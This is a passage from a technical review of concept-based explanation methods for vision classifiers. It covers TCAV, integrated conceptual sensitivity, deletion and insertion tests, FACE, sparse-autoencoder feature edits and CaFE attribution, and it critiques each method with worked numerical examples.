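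This addresses the instability, but the score still doesn't measure how large the derivative is, because it compares the derivative with its uncertainty. With enough pictures, $\tau_i$ for the brownish tint might shrink to 0.002. The tint's slope of 0.01 would then be five standard deviations above zero, and the tint would again score almost exactly 1, as stripes do.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

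Schrouff and colleagues proposed a score that keeps the size. Integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) compares the activations $a$ with a baseline $a'$ that stands for "no information", such as the activations of a black image:

$$\text{ICS}=\big[(a-a')\cdot v\big]\int_0^1 \nabla g_c\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v\;d\alpha .$$

The bracket is the distance between the image and the baseline along the concept vector, and the integral is the average slope between them. If a zebra picture lies 2 units from the baseline along both vectors, stripes score 10 and the brownish tint scores 0.02. Using the average slope also helps when the output has levelled off at the image, because the derivative there would be close to zero. Averaging ICS over a class gives a class-level score.

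In the network that classified bars, ICS for colour was close to zero, while orientation accounted for about 50 percentage points of the predicted probability. Schrouff and colleagues also tested larger networks on photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. For concepts that would not help a network classify the images, TCAV scores tended to be 0 or 1, while ICS stayed near zero.

Schrouff and colleagues then tried both scores on ImageNet's "basketball" class. The TCAV scores were 1 for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, 0.91 for the players' perceived race and 0.85 for their perceived gender. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for race and gender were no different from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels. They caution that this doesn't prove the model is unbiased.

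A poor concept vector also lowers ICS. In the bars experiment, cutting the number of example pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1 shrank the gap between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. The classifier behind the race vector was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the basketball concepts. A low ICS for race could therefore mean that the model doesn't use race, or that the vector doesn't represent it well.

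ICS helped people predict a model's behaviour. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners whether a classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People without explanations were right 69% of the time, and people who saw only class-level scores were right 65% of the time. Those who also saw ICS scores for each picture were right 82% of the time. But on the 11 pictures that the model got wrong, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. People most need an explanation for pictures like these, because they can't predict the model's answer by assuming it matches their own.

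### Scores for a whole dictionary

TCAV and ICS take one concept vector at a time. With a dictionary, we can vary the amounts of the concepts directly and see what happens to the logit. Write $G(u)=g_c\big(\sum_j u_j v_j\big)$ for the logit that the head produces from the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues showed that the methods people use to score pixels then carry over to concepts. Four of the main ones are:

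| Method | Score of concept $j$ | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $u_j\,\dfrac{\partial G}{\partial u_j}(u)$ | the slope at this image stays the same all the way down to $u_j=0$ |
| Integrated gradients | $(u_j-u'_j)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial u_j}\big(u'+\alpha(u-u')\big)\,d\alpha$ | the baseline $u'$, usually all zeros, is a sensible "no concepts" state |
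| Occlusion | $G(u)-G(u\text{ with }u_j=0)$ | removing one concept while the others stay is a fair test |
| Sobol index | $\dfrac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G(u\odot m)\mid m_{\sim j})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(G(u\odot m))}$ | random dimming of the concepts gives realistic activations, and the direction of an effect doesn't matter |

To compute the Sobol index, CRAFT multiplies each concept $j$ by a random number $m_j$ between 0 and 1 and measures the variance of the logit. Concept $j$'s score is the average share of that variance that remains when only $m_j$ varies and the other multipliers, written $m_{\sim j}$, stay fixed.

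These methods can give very different answers when concepts can stand in for each other. Suppose a model recognises a zebra from either stripes or mane, so that $G(u)=\min(1,\,u_{\text{stripes}}+u_{\text{mane}})$, and a picture has both at full strength. For stripes, the scores are:

- Gradient × input gives 0, because a little less of the stripes changes nothing.
- Occlusion also gives 0, because the mane is enough by itself.
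- Integrated gradients gives 0.5. On the way up from zero, the logit rises during the first half of the path, and the two concepts share the credit.
- The Sobol index gives 0.6. The two indices add up to 1.2 because each includes the interaction between stripes and mane.

None of these is a miscalculation, but a reader who took occlusion's 0 to mean that the model ignores stripes would be wrong.

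### Why the methods agree at the penultimate layer

In the penultimate layer the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so it splits exactly into one term per concept:

$$g_c(a)=\beta+\sum_j \underbrace{u_j\,(w\cdot v_j)}_{\text{contribution of concept }j}+\;w\cdot(a-\hat a).$$

Setting $u_j$ to zero lowers the logit by $u_j(w\cdot v_j)$, whatever the values of the other concepts. Gradient × input, occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all return exactly this number. RISE, which averages the output over random maskings, returns half this number plus a constant, so it ranks the concepts in the same order.

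Fel and colleagues proved that these four methods are therefore optimal on three common measures of faithfulness. Two are deletion and insertion curves, which track the logit as concepts are removed or restored in order of importance. If each concept's contribution doesn't depend on which other concepts are present, removing concepts from the largest contribution to the smallest lowers the logit fastest. The third measure is the correlation, across randomly removed sets of concepts, between each set's summed scores and the resulting drop in the logit. For these methods, that correlation is 1.

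Sobol indices are not among the four because, in the linear case, they are proportional to the square of the contribution, which removes its sign. If three concepts contribute +3, +1 and −2, their Sobol indices are 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29, so the concept that counts against the class ranks second. Removing it second would raise the logit. The plain gradient also fails, because it leaves out $u_j$ and so gives a concept the same score in every image, including those where the concept is absent.

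"Optimal" here means optimal for a given dictionary and for the logit. The term $w\cdot(a-\hat a)$ belongs to no concept, so the scores leave out whatever the dictionary missed. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) notes that converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear, even when the head is linear. The conversion also depends on the logits of the other classes. A concept that adds 2 to the zebra logit and 3 to the horse logit makes "zebra" less likely relative to "horse", even though it raises the zebra logit.

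The choice of dictionary can change which concept ranks highest. For pictures of rabbits, Bhusal and colleagues used Sobol indices to rank the concepts from CRAFT and from their own method, FACE. CRAFT's top concept was the head, and FACE's was the fur on the body. FACE adds a penalty to the factorisation whenever the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. This matters because with CRAFT's reconstructions, the classifier recognised only 40% of the "train" pictures it had originally got right. But the penalty wouldn't help with a merged concept, such as one that combines stripes and grass, if it already gives the right predictions on the training pictures.

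The proof does not apply earlier in the network, because the layers between the concepts and the output are not linear. A concept's contribution then depends on which others are present, as with the stripes and the mane, and no single number per concept can describe every combination. B-cos models are designed so that their outputs break down exactly into contributions, which avoids this problem. Fel and colleagues tested eight scoring methods at four depths of a ResNet-50, and on average all three faithfulness measures were better towards the end of the network. The dictionaries also tended to be better there, so non-linearity may not be the only cause.

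This makes the penultimate layer attractive. But a class's concepts tend to merge near the output, so an analyst may get exact scores for concepts that are harder to name.

### When the concept vector is wrong

All of these scores depend on the concept vector being labelled correctly. If a vector labelled "stripes" represents something else, even a mathematically exact score will measure the contribution of that other thing. A vector can be mislabelled in at least four ways.

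**The example pictures.** Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), as *Explaining Explainability* reports, that concept vectors are sensitive to the choice of example images. The comparison pictures matter as much as the pictures of the concept. This is easiest to see in the simplest kind of concept vector, which is just the difference between two averages:

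$$v=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{comparison}} .$$

*Explaining Explainability* examines concept vectors for a network that detects melanoma. The classifiers behind the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random skin pictures for comparison, and 60–75% accurate with pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. But with the labelled pictures, the vectors for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because they shared the same comparison pictures. The paper concludes that neither set of vectors can produce meaningful scores. Worryingly, the scores still looked plausible, as many were consistent across layers and the irregular features that doctors associate with cancer scored high.

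**Entanglement.** In *Explaining Explainability*, the vectors for red and triangle are entangled, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so the paper considers it unlikely that the network used colour. Colour could still have changed the logit without changing a decision, but entanglement alone is enough to explain the score. If the vector for red points even slightly towards triangles, the derivative along it is positive, and TCAV counts only the derivative's sign, not its size.

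As a partial remedy for related concepts, Kim and colleagues suggest training the vector on one concept against the other, for example brown hair against black hair. The score then concerns only the difference between them.

Concept vectors for the same concept in different layers can give contradictory scores. In a ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no clear influence in earlier ones, although the classifiers for stripes were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. *Explaining Explainability* also proves that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute roughly the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats along the concept vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition, so tests in two layers examine two versions of the concept.

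The layers disagreed completely in about 2% of the concept-class pairs tested on ImageNet, but in 14% of pairs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest on whether the concept scored above random vectors. Testing several layers is worthwhile, and a split is best treated as inconclusive.

Activations in a convolutional network depend on where things are in the image. If the stripes in the example pictures are always on the left, the vector represents "stripes on the left". An analyst can map the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each position to see which areas of the image it depends on most. In the melanoma network, the vector for "dark borders" depended mostly on the top edge. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the classifier more accurate, but the map stayed lopsided.

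### Generated concept images

Collecting example pictures takes a lot of work, and an image generator could make them instead. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated pictures give the same explanations as real photographs. For 41 concepts, from "striped" to "cast iron", they produced 200 pictures of each with Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1. They compared the resulting concept vectors with ones trained on real photographs, in four classifiers.

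The average cosine similarity between vectors from real pictures and vectors from generated ones was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion, where 1 would mean the same direction. It varied a great deal by concept. With Stable Diffusion, it was 0.87 for "honeycombed" and 0.28 for "cast iron". Generated pictures of a concept also resembled each other more than real ones did, which made their vectors look more stable. An analyst who checks a vector only by retraining it on different subsets of the pictures could easily prefer the generated version just because its pictures are more alike.

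Replacing real pictures of a concept with generated ones changed its importance score, which is based on integrated gradients, by about 0.04 on average. For comparison, removing the concept from the class pictures lowered the score by an average of 0.031 with real concept pictures and 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. Astolfi and colleagues had GPT-Image-1 make these edits, for instance by taking away the grass around a golf ball. Changing the source of the concept pictures therefore seems to matter about as much as deleting the concept, though the comparison is rough because the 0.04 figure ignores the sign of each change and the others don't.

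The edited pictures also give some reason to trust the real photographs more, because with real photographs a larger fall in importance tended to go with a larger fall in the model's probability for the class (a rank correlation of 0.66). But real photographs are not ground truth either. Astolfi and colleagues didn't compare vectors from two independent collections of real photographs, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to generation and how much would appear with any new set of examples.

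## Remove, restore and change concepts inside the model

An importance score predicts how the output would change if a concept were weaker or missing. The most direct way to test this prediction is to remove the concept from the activations, run the head again and measure how the output changes. The result depends on what the analyst replaces the concept with, which run they compare against, and how many concepts they remove at once.

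### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test starts from a ranking of the concepts and goes as follows:

1. Run the head on the full reconstruction and record the output.
2. Set the top-ranked concept to a baseline value, usually zero, and record the output again.
3. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier concepts out, until none remain.
4. Plot the output against the number of concepts removed and measure the area under the curve.

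With a good ranking, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with every concept at its baseline and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. The output can be a logit, a probability, or accuracy over many images.

Suppose a zebra logit of 10 consists of 5 from stripes, 3 from the mane, 1 from the hooves and 1 from the tail. If $L_t$ is the logit after $t$ deletions and there are $k$ concepts, the normalised area is

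$$\text{area}=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\frac{L_{t-1}+L_t}{2L_0}.$$

| Order of deletion | Logit after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution first | 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.325 |
| Smallest contribution first | 10, 9, 8, 5, 0 | 0.675 |

Random orders give an average area of 0.5. Restoring the concepts with the largest contributions first gives logits of 0, 5, 8, 9 and 10 and an area of 0.675, which is 1 minus the deletion area. The two areas always sum to 1 when contributions add up, so insertion provides no more information than deletion at the penultimate layer. Ranking by contribution is also provably optimal there, so a good result shows only that the contributions were calculated and ranked correctly. The tests are more informative earlier in the network, where concepts interact.

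The area also depends on how evenly the contributions are spread across concepts. Four concepts that contribute 2.5 each give an area of 0.5 in any order. If one concept contributes 9.7 and the other three contribute 0.1 each, the correct order gives an area of 0.14. Both rankings are correct, but the second looks far better. Areas are therefore safest for comparing rankings of the same dictionary, with random orders included as a baseline.

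Papers differ on whether a high or low deletion score is good. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) masks or reveals segments of the image instead of changing activations. It reports the area under the curve, so a low deletion score is good. Bhusal and colleagues report the area over the curve, so a high score is good.

### FACE: training the dictionary to keep the prediction

FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, fits a non-negative factorisation for each class by minimising

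$$\tfrac12\lVert A-UV^\top\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p).$$

Here $p$ is the class probabilities from the real activations and $\hat p$ is those from the reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they match. On ImageNet pictures in a ResNet-34, an older factorisation method called ICE reconstructed the activations more accurately than CRAFT or FACE but changed the predictions more. Its mean squared error was 0.296, against 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE, and its KL divergence was 0.359, against 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE.

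For the deletion and insertion tests they used 25 concepts per class, ranked them by Sobol index, and zeroed or restored each one at every position in the image. Their deletion score is

$$\text{C-Del}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{t=1}^{k}(\text{acc}_0-\text{acc}_t),$$

where $\text{acc}_t$ is the accuracy after $t$ deletions. Higher is better for both scores in this table, which gives the ResNet-34 results:

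| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | CelebA insertion | CelebA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

FACE also led on a third dataset, COCO, and in a second network, MobileNetV2. FACE's reconstructions start at 100% accuracy on the ImageNet classes, so a deletion score of 0.891 means accuracy averaged about 7% over the 25 deletion steps.

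On CelebA, where the model sorts portraits into three hair colours and "wearing hat", FACE scores high on insertion but much lower on deletion. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that with only four classes, a few features are enough to restore the prediction, while removing them may not fully disrupt it. Chance accuracy probably lowers the deletion score too. Once every concept is zero, the head receives the same blank input for every portrait, so it always predicts the same class. If the four classes are equally common, its accuracy is then 25%, and a curve that drops to this level at the first deletion and stays there scores only $0.75\times 25/26\approx 0.72$.

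I would be cautious about reading the gap between FACE and CRAFT as a gap in faithfulness. 

Three things inflate FACE's lead in deletion score. First, under this formula, a dictionary that already loses predictions has less accuracy left to lose. CRAFT starts at 40% on "train", which caps its deletion score at about 0.38 however well it ranks the concepts. Second, FACE's importance is concentrated in fewer concepts. With 25 concepts, the Gini index is 0.96 if one concept has all the importance and 0.92 if two share it equally. FACE scored 0.895 on ImageNet with ResNet-34 and 0.947 with MobileNetV2, so the order of the less important concepts hardly matters. Third, FACE uses the head's output in training, while the other methods use the head only in the test.

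On ImageNet and COCO, a penalty strength $\lambda$ of about $10^{-5}$ improved both scores, but values above roughly $10^3$ sharply lowered them.

### Sufficient and necessary sets

An insertion or deletion curve adds or removes concepts in a single order, so it tests only a few combinations. A set of concepts is *sufficient* if keeping it and erasing the rest preserves the prediction, and *necessary* if erasing only that set changes the prediction. Insertion is used to find sufficient sets, and deletion to find necessary ones. A minimal sufficient set is called an abductive explanation, and a minimal necessary set is called a contrastive explanation.

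In the zebra example, suppose the only rival is "horse", with a logit fixed at 4.5. Stripes alone give 5, which is enough for "zebra". The mane, hooves and tail together also give 5, so they are enough without the stripes. Erasing the stripes therefore changes nothing. To get "horse", the analyst has to erase the stripes and at least one other concept:

- Minimal sufficient sets: {stripes}; {mane, hooves, tail}.
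- Minimal necessary sets: {stripes, mane}; {stripes, hooves}; {stripes, tail}.

"Minimal" means no member can be dropped. The most important concept here is sufficient by itself but not necessary by itself, which a single importance score can't represent.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* describes a search for all such sets. Its vocabularies contain 150 to 300 concepts, and 300 concepts have about $2\times10^{90}$ subsets. Checking even one set takes a lot of computation, because a strictly sufficient set must preserve the prediction no matter which other concepts are present.

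The paper assumes that restoring a concept never turns the model away from its original prediction, which reduces each check to one run of the head. One of its three algorithms tries every set of up to two concepts. Another relies on the fact that every sufficient set shares a concept with every necessary set. (If they shared none, erasing the necessary set would leave the sufficient one intact, and the prediction could not change.) The last takes sets found for some images and tries them on the others.

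The assumption often fails. If a saddle lowers the zebra logit by 1, stripes alone still give 5, but stripes and saddle together give 4, and the model predicts "horse". In the paper's own check, adding up to ten random concepts to a supposedly sufficient set preserved the prediction 99% of the time for lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture, but only 53% of the time for rivers that a ResNet18 mistook for cropland. For minimal necessary sets, the paper proves that the quick check identifies them correctly without the assumption.

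There is also more than one way to erase a concept. The paper compares three:

- Ortho makes the activations perpendicular to the erased concept vectors and preserves their projections onto the others.
- SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a sparse sum of concept vectors and sets the erased concept's weight to zero.
- LEACE applies a transformation, learned from labelled examples, after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

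No erasure method was consistently best. With Ortho, the second algorithm found an average of 43 sufficient sets for each correctly classified car, and sharing sets between images raised that to 548, so the count depends as much on the search as on the model. However, for each of the four behaviours in the main results, five or fewer sets covered every image with at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than larger sets.

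Some of the common sets are strange, such as "fairy" alone and "coal" alone for satellite pictures that CLIP correctly labelled as annual crops. CLIP may associate coal with fields, or activations with nearly everything removed may lie so close to a class boundary that almost any remaining concept moves them across it.

### Changing one sparse feature

With a sparse autoencoder, an analyst can also set a single feature to zero (ablation), raise it (amplification, or steering), or change it only in chosen patches. But passing activations through the autoencoder already changes them. If the original logit is 10, the reconstruction gives 8, and the reconstruction without feature $j$ gives 7.9, then removing the feature lowers the logit by 0.1. Comparing 7.9 with the original 10 would give an effect of 2.1, of which 2 is reconstruction error. For the VGG19 models, SpLiCE's reconstruction often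 changed the prediction before any concept was erased, so the paper dropped SpLiCE for those models.

One remedy is to compare with the reconstructed run. The other is to add the reconstruction error back after the edit, which gives

$$a'=\hat a'+(a-\hat a)=a+(u'_j-u_j)\,v_j .$$

When the error is added back, the other concepts' contributions cancel, so the edit only moves the real activations along one concept vector. If only a linear head follows the edited layer, both remedies give the same effect for an ablation, $u_j(w\cdot v_j)$. For edits earlier in the network, they can differ because they start from different activations. Adding the error back keeps the run closer to the real model, but if the dictionary captured only part of "stripes", the rest stays in the error and the ablation understates the concept's effect.

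### Edits to a blue jay and a beach

In one experiment, Stevens and colleagues selected the wing of a blue jay in a photograph. One of the features most active there had blue feathers in the other images that activated it most. When they reduced this feature, a classifier built on CLIP changed its prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

In another experiment, they trained a linear head on DINOv2 to label each patch of a scene, found a feature for sand, and suppressed it in every patch. The head relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water" and left the other labels mostly unchanged. This result is stronger because the edited activations still passed through DINOv2's final transformer layer, where patches exchange information and the edit could have disrupted other patches.

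Both changes are specific, which counts in their favour, since crude damage to the network would be less likely to produce a sensible second choice. But if the nutcracker was already the runner-up, suppressing a feature for "blue jay wing" could have produced the first result just as suppressing one for blue feathers could. Suppressing the same feature in other blue birds, and a different feature in the same jay, would help to show which of the two the feature represents. The evidence is also qualitative. Stevens and colleagues found their features by exploring interactively and give no average effect or failure rate, so the edits show that such control is possible but not how often it works.

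### Eight aircraft features that flipped no prediction

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports averages, which are much less encouraging. The study used a ConvNeXt classifier that sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature layer has a 7 × 7 grid of locations. From 8,192 sparse features, the author chose eight that seemed to stand for things like landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most.

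| Intervention | Average drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero at its strongest location | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature set to zero at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0% |
| 3 × 3 region around the patch blurred in the image | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 region blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The drops for the features are relative to the reconstructed run. The first drop is so small partly because the head averages over the 49 locations, which shrinks an edit at one location by a factor of 49 before it reaches the classifier.

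Zeroing a random feature lowered the logit by almost nothing, but this is a weak control for the 0.098 drop because a random feature in a sparse dictionary is usually already zero. A fairer control would be to zero another feature that is active at the same place with similar strength.

The two kinds of test also rank the features differently. One of the eight features responds mainly to flap track fairings, the streamlined housings under a wing. Blurring around its patches changed 54% of predictions, the largest effect among the eight, while suppressing the feature everywhere caused a drop of 0.012, the smallest. So a feature can mark a region the model relies on even if the feature itself provides little of the evidence there.

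### What a null result means

The study attributes this to the classifier spreading its evidence over many features and locations. The measurements are consistent with that explanation. The global ablations lowered the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival by 0.113 on average, and the 3 × 3 blurs lowered it by 4.909. If effects were additive, ablating about 43 features with that average effect would match one blur. The comparison is rough, since a blur removes everything in the region and may also create patterns the model has rarely encountered.

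Counting changed predictions can miss features that each contribute a little. If 60 features each add 0.1 to a margin of 6, removing any one leaves a margin of 5.9 and the same prediction, though together they account for the whole margin. The change in the logit or margin is more informative. When there are many small contributions, the right test is to remove a group of features and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size and activity.

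How the analyst chose the features also matters. The eight aircraft features were visually interpretable and varied, but the analyst didn't select them for high importance scores. The result is therefore good evidence that an easily recognised feature can matter little on its own, but poor evidence that none of the other 8,184 features matters more. If removing a high-scoring feature has no effect, either the score is suspect or another feature carries the same information.

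### Objections to editing activations

**Unnatural activations.** An edit can produce activations that no image would, so a large change in the output may reflect general damage rather than the loss of a concept. Insertion curves for FACE, for example, start with a layer full of zeros. An analyst can measure how far the edited activations lie from real ones, as with reconstructions, and compare the edit's effect with the effect of an equally large edit in another direction. Amplifying a feature is safer within the range of values it takes on real images. Editing the image instead avoids impossible activations, but masks and blurs can make the image itself unnatural.

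**Redundant features.** If either stripes or a mane is enough for the model to predict "zebra", removing one concept at a time misses both, as occlusion does, because the remaining one still supports the prediction. Inserting each concept alone reveals both, because either one restores the prediction. A search for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction also works, and returns the pair. The number of sets to test grows quickly with their size, so in practice analysts have to guess which features might substitute for each other, for example those that are active on the same patches.

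A concept can be removed by replacing its value with zero or with its mean. Suppose the value is 3 in an image and 2.5 on average, and each unit adds 2 to the logit. Replacing it with zero lowers the logit by 6, which is the effect of having the concept at all. Replacing it with the mean lowers the logit by 1, which is the effect of having more of the concept than usual. Both are valid, but a paper has to state which it used. The mean should come from images of many classes, because a mean taken only from zebra images would already include plenty of stripes and would hide their effect.

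For truly sparse features, the choice between zero and the mean matters little. A feature that is 5 on 1% of patches and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.05. Because zero is a normal value for such a feature, ablating it is less disruptive than ablating a concept that is always present. Turning all features off still has different results in different methods. In FACE it gives all-zero activations, whereas the aircraft study subtracts the average activation before training, so there it gives something close to an average patch.

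Deleting a feature can't show that it combines two concepts. With the dictionary that merges stripes and grass, deleting the merged feature from a picture of a zebra on grass lowers the logit from 1 to 0, and restoring it brings the logit back to 1. The feature passes both tests perfectly, even if the analyst has labelled it "grass".

In a picture of grass with no zebra, an analyst can see the problem only by checking the logit before the edit as well as the change. The real logit is 0, so there is no zebra evidence to remove. Yet deleting the feature with the error added back moves the activations from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ and the logit to −0.5. Comparing with the reconstructed run doesn't help, because its logit falls from 0.5 to 0, the same drop of 0.5. An analyst who looked only at drops would conclude that grass supports "zebra" in this model.

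## Find which part of the image drives a feature

Ablating a feature tests only what happens after the feature switches on, so it doesn't reveal whether the label is wrong. To check the label, an analyst has to find out what in the image switched the feature on.

### Top images and activation maps

The usual way to interpret a sparse feature is to run a large collection of images through the encoder and the SAE, rank them by the feature's highest value, and look at the top few. The analyst makes an activation map of each, which colours every patch by the feature's value there, and names whatever the brightest patches have in common. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) automated the naming in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* by having Gemma 3, a model that handles both images and text, caption the nine patches that activated each feature most.

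This works reasonably well in a convolutional network, where an activation depends mostly on the pixels around its location. A vision transformer has no such limit. Leaving out some details, each attention layer updates the vector $h_p$ of patch $p$ by

$$h_p \;\leftarrow\; h_p+\sum_q \alpha_{pq}\,W h_q ,$$

where the sum runs over all patches $q$, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\alpha_{pq}$ is the weight of patch $q$ in the update. After a single such layer, a patch's vector can contain information from anywhere in the image. A high value at patch $p$ shows where the evidence for the feature ended up, which may be far from where it came from.

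Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one photograph, it was strongest on a patch of floor in the background, but they traced the activation back to some spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Someone trying to name the feature from a crop of its strongest patch would have seen only the floor.

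### Background patches with information about the whole image

Some transformers produce a few patches with enormous activations, which are especially misleading. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), a classifier given the vector from just one of these patches identified the image's class much more accurately than one given the vector from an ordinary patch, but the large vectors had lost information about their own part of the image. The paper's hypothesis is that the network learns to use redundant patches as storage. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large values to a small set of neurons.

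These patches tend to lie in plain background, so the top patches for a feature that fires on them will show sky, walls and grass, whatever the feature represents. Varma and colleagues trained SAEs on the largest patch vectors in DINOv2 and concluded, mainly from the captions, that these patches carry texture and background structure. But a caption describes the pixels under a patch, so it would mention background even if the vector held the identity of an object elsewhere in the image. They also found a similar grouping when they mapped the activations into CLIP's space, so they may still be right about this model. However, they used the small version of DINOv2 and took the largest 2.37% of patch vectors, and this may not be the same phenomenon that the earlier work found in large models.

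Registers, the extra slots that take over this storage, can make the network's summary of the image harder to trace to a place in the image, because the network may build that summary from the registers instead of from the patches, according to *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025). *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) suggests that registers may also be insufficient in larger models.

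### Shift the picture by one patch

Ro and colleagues devised a check that takes little compute for finding features whose activation location means little. For each feature, they take the five images that activate it most and cut two crops from each, offset diagonally by one patch. The crops share nearly all their content, so a feature tied to something visible should activate on the same thing in both. They then measure how far the activation would have to move, on average, to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, and divide that distance by the diagonal of the shared area.

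In the final layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, 4,881 of 32,768 features (15%) scored above the cutoff of 0.20, which corresponds to a move of about four patches on a 15 × 15 grid. The share was 29% in a smaller CLIP model and 32% in a higher-resolution one. These shares aren't strictly comparable, because each model's cutoff was set from the shape of its own score distribution.

A high score is a good reason to distrust the activation map, but a low score is weaker evidence that the map is right, because it shows only that the location is stable. Suppose a feature fires on a dog's collar whenever a dog's face is above it. Both crops contain the face and the collar, so the map stays on the collar and the score is low, even though the face makes the feature fire.

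### CaFE: trace the activation back to the input

Han and colleagues call their method CaFE, for Causal Feature Explanation. It treats the feature the way a heatmap treats a class:

1. Pick a feature and an image, and take the feature's activation at its strongest location as the target.
2. Use an attribution method to score how much each input patch contributed to that activation, working back through the SAE's encoder and then the transformer. The map of scores is the feature's "effective receptive field".
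3. Start from a blank image, restore the patches from the highest score to the lowest, and record how quickly the activation recovers.

The third step is an insertion test like the ones for concepts, but the analyst restores pieces of the image and measures the feature instead of the class. CaFE also works for features of the class token, the extra vector that summarises the whole image. These features have no location, so they have no top patch to show.

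Han and colleagues tested CaFE on CLIP ViT-L/14, training a separate Matryoshka SAE for each layer on 500 million ImageNet patches, although the loss they print is for an ordinary ReLU SAE. They compared four attribution methods with the usual ranking of patches by the feature's own activation. The best was AttnLRP, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed. Across the layers, adding patches in AttnLRP's order restored the feature's activation faster than adding them in activation order. Even features that activate on the patches that drive them showed a modest gain. The paper plots the areas under the restoration curves but doesn't list the values, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

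Han and colleagues also checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand for ones whose strongest patches didn't match their attribution maps. They found few before layer 9, all class-token features. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. With only 100 features, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%, and they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. Most features in that layer still fired roughly where their evidence was, so activation maps are often right, but you can't tell from a map alone whether that map is right.

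### When a feature needs two things at once

The abstract of the CaFE paper mentions a "roaring face" feature that requires eyes and a nose together, not just an open mouth. An analyst who saw bright patches on open mouths would probably have labelled the feature "open mouth", which is the kind of mistake the method should catch. But the paper gives no measurements for this feature, and an attribution map can't establish that a feature requires two things.

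Let $e$ and $n$ be the visibility of the eyes and the nose, each from 0 to 1, and compare two possible features:

$$u_{\text{both}}=6\,e\,n,\qquad u_{\text{either}}=3e+3n .$$

When the eyes and nose are both fully visible, each feature has the value 6. Integrated gradients from a blank image assigns 3 to the eyes and 3 to the nose for both features, so the maps are identical. But the features differ when the analyst shows only the eyes, with the first at 0 and the second at 3. Han and colleagues say the "Despair" feature fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. Supporting that claim likewise requires the feature's value for the pills alone, the face alone, both and neither.

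### The attribution method needs its own test

The four attribution methods gave different insertion curves for the same features, so their maps can't all be equally good guides to what drives an activation. Han and colleagues prefer AttnLRP partly because it did best on the insertion test, so confidence in its maps depends on that test. The test includes mostly blank photographs, which are unlike anything CLIP trained on, and a feature might respond to the sharp edge of a lone patch. Attribution methods can also easily beat activation order on non-local features, because activation order is by definition a poor guide to them. A random order, or one that starts with the main object, would be a more informative baseline.

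The same researchers were more careful in a follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). They renamed the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, described insertion as a "proxy", and said they weren't claiming formal causal identification. That caution seems right to me for a method whose main output is an attribution map.

The follow-up also describes a layer-22 feature labelled "Three". The patches that activated it most strongly looked arbitrary, but the attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The label fits, though the researchers chose it after seeing the maps. Pictures of two and four similar objects would test the label properly.

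### Reading an object's position from a blank image

Choosing which patches to read can create a result by itself. *Sparse Groundings*, a benchmark for claims about what visual representations contain, demonstrates this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from activations. It compares three sets of patches, all of the same size:

- the patches that cover the object;
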